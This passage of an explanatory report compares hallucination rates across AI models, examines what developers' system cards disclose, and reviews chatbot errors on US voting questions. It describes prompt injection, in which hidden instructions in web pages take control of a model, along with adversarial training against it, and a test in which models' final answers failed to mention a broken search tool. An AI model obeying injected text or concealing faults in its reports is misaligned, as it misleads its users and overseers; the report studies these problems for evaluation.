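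The models with the lowest hallucination rates are not the most knowledgeable either. On the new questions, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but it must have got fewer than about half the questions right, since its net score was outside the top three. On the old questions, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. It has about a billion weights and presumably answered very few questions.

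Among these models, higher accuracy does not reliably go with less guessing. They are a selection of mostly leading models, so they cannot establish how accuracy and guessing are related in general. Artificial Analysis finds a strong relationship between accuracy and size among open-weight models, which suggests that much of the gain in knowledge comes from building larger models.

### What the developers disclose

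OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes a hallucination test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI removed identifying details, gave the conversations to Astra, and measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings with little reasoning. In the section on hallucination, OpenAI does not mention whether the models could search the web and does not attribute the improvement to any training method.

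The choice of conversations may overstate the new model's improvement. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, their errors are unrelated, and each repeats its mistakes when asked again. A test made only of questions the first model got wrong would show an error rate of 100% for the first and 10% for the second, although they are equally accurate overall. OpenAI does not specify which earlier models made the flagged errors, so the size of this effect is unclear. It warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Neither measure counts abstentions, so a model could improve on both by answering less.

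The system card credits adversarial training with reducing a different problem, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model that reads it. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker that searches for such instructions, while preserving the model's ability to do legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell about eighteenfold. On 1,810 attacks collected by an outside company, Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

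At least one leading model has therefore been trained adversarially to ignore hidden instructions, whatever their content. That is a clear target, but adversarial training has no such target when facts are missing from the training data.

Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to hallucination. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a web search, but with a broken search tool, and measured how often their final answers failed to mention the fault. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. OpenAI links Astra's better overall behaviour to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, but it does not separate their effects or apply the explanation to factual errors.

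Anthropic discloses more about its aims than its methods. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reducing hallucination was a core training objective for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested that model without web search or other tools on AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. For the later Mythos 5 and Fable 5, *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the system card for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, describes training in essentially the same terms as earlier cards.

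Robustness and honesty may conflict, but the only hint of this is a commentator's reading of a system card. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that the model was more honest than its predecessor but somewhat easier to attack with prompt injections. The likely reason, according to thezvi, is that Anthropic removed some training against such attacks because it encouraged dishonesty. The gain in honesty was largest in the model's behaviour as an agent, which is different from recalling facts.

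### Why a new release cannot identify the cause

Counting right, wrong and abstained answers helps to narrow down what changed between two models. If accuracy stays level while wrong answers fall, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model has probably become better at abstaining. It is much harder to tell why, because abstention examples in the fine-tuning data, a reward that penalises wrong answers, or a new instruction in the prompt could each produce the same figures.

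Developers also change many things at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Suppose a new release has an error rate 10 points lower than the old one. Better data might have lowered the rate by 12 points while a regularisation penalty raised it by 2, or the penalty might have produced the whole reduction, and the published result would be the same either way.

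The evidence lacks a comparison between models that differ in only one respect, like Wei and colleagues' comparison of two rewards. Developers could run such a comparison on a smaller model and publish the result without revealing their full training recipe. Until they do, if a system card does not mention adversarial training or regularisation against hallucination, that is not evidence that the developer used neither. Penalties such as weight decay are so common that a developer might not think them worth mentioning.

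### Chatbots and voting rules

Tests of memory also leave out much of what people experience, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a field test done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The test used real voters' questions and covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews.

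In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

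Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still refining them.

All seven products cited betting sites when asked who was winning a race, so they could evidently search the web for at least some questions. It is unclear from NPR's account whether Claude searched before giving the wrong deadlines. Election rules change, so a model that answers from memory may correctly recall a deadline that no longer applies, and training it to recall that date more consistently would not help.

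Search brings a different risk, because chatbots may rely on untrustworthy pages. When a question repeated an attack on a candidate, the chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy sites. Campaigns also write pages specifically for chatbots to repeat. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions offers no obvious protection against such pages, because they contain claims rather than instructions.

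Another nonprofit got much better results from two of these companies' products. According to CyberScoop, it collected nearly a thousand responses in six swing states over two rounds of testing. In 2025, 6.9% of responses from Google AI and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT contained verifiable factual errors. A 2026 retest in three of the states found no such errors from either product. In the other nonprofit's test, ChatGPT erred on a tenth of the voting questions, but that test used different questions and also counted outdated answers. Neither the tenth nor the zero is therefore a general error rate for ChatGPT.
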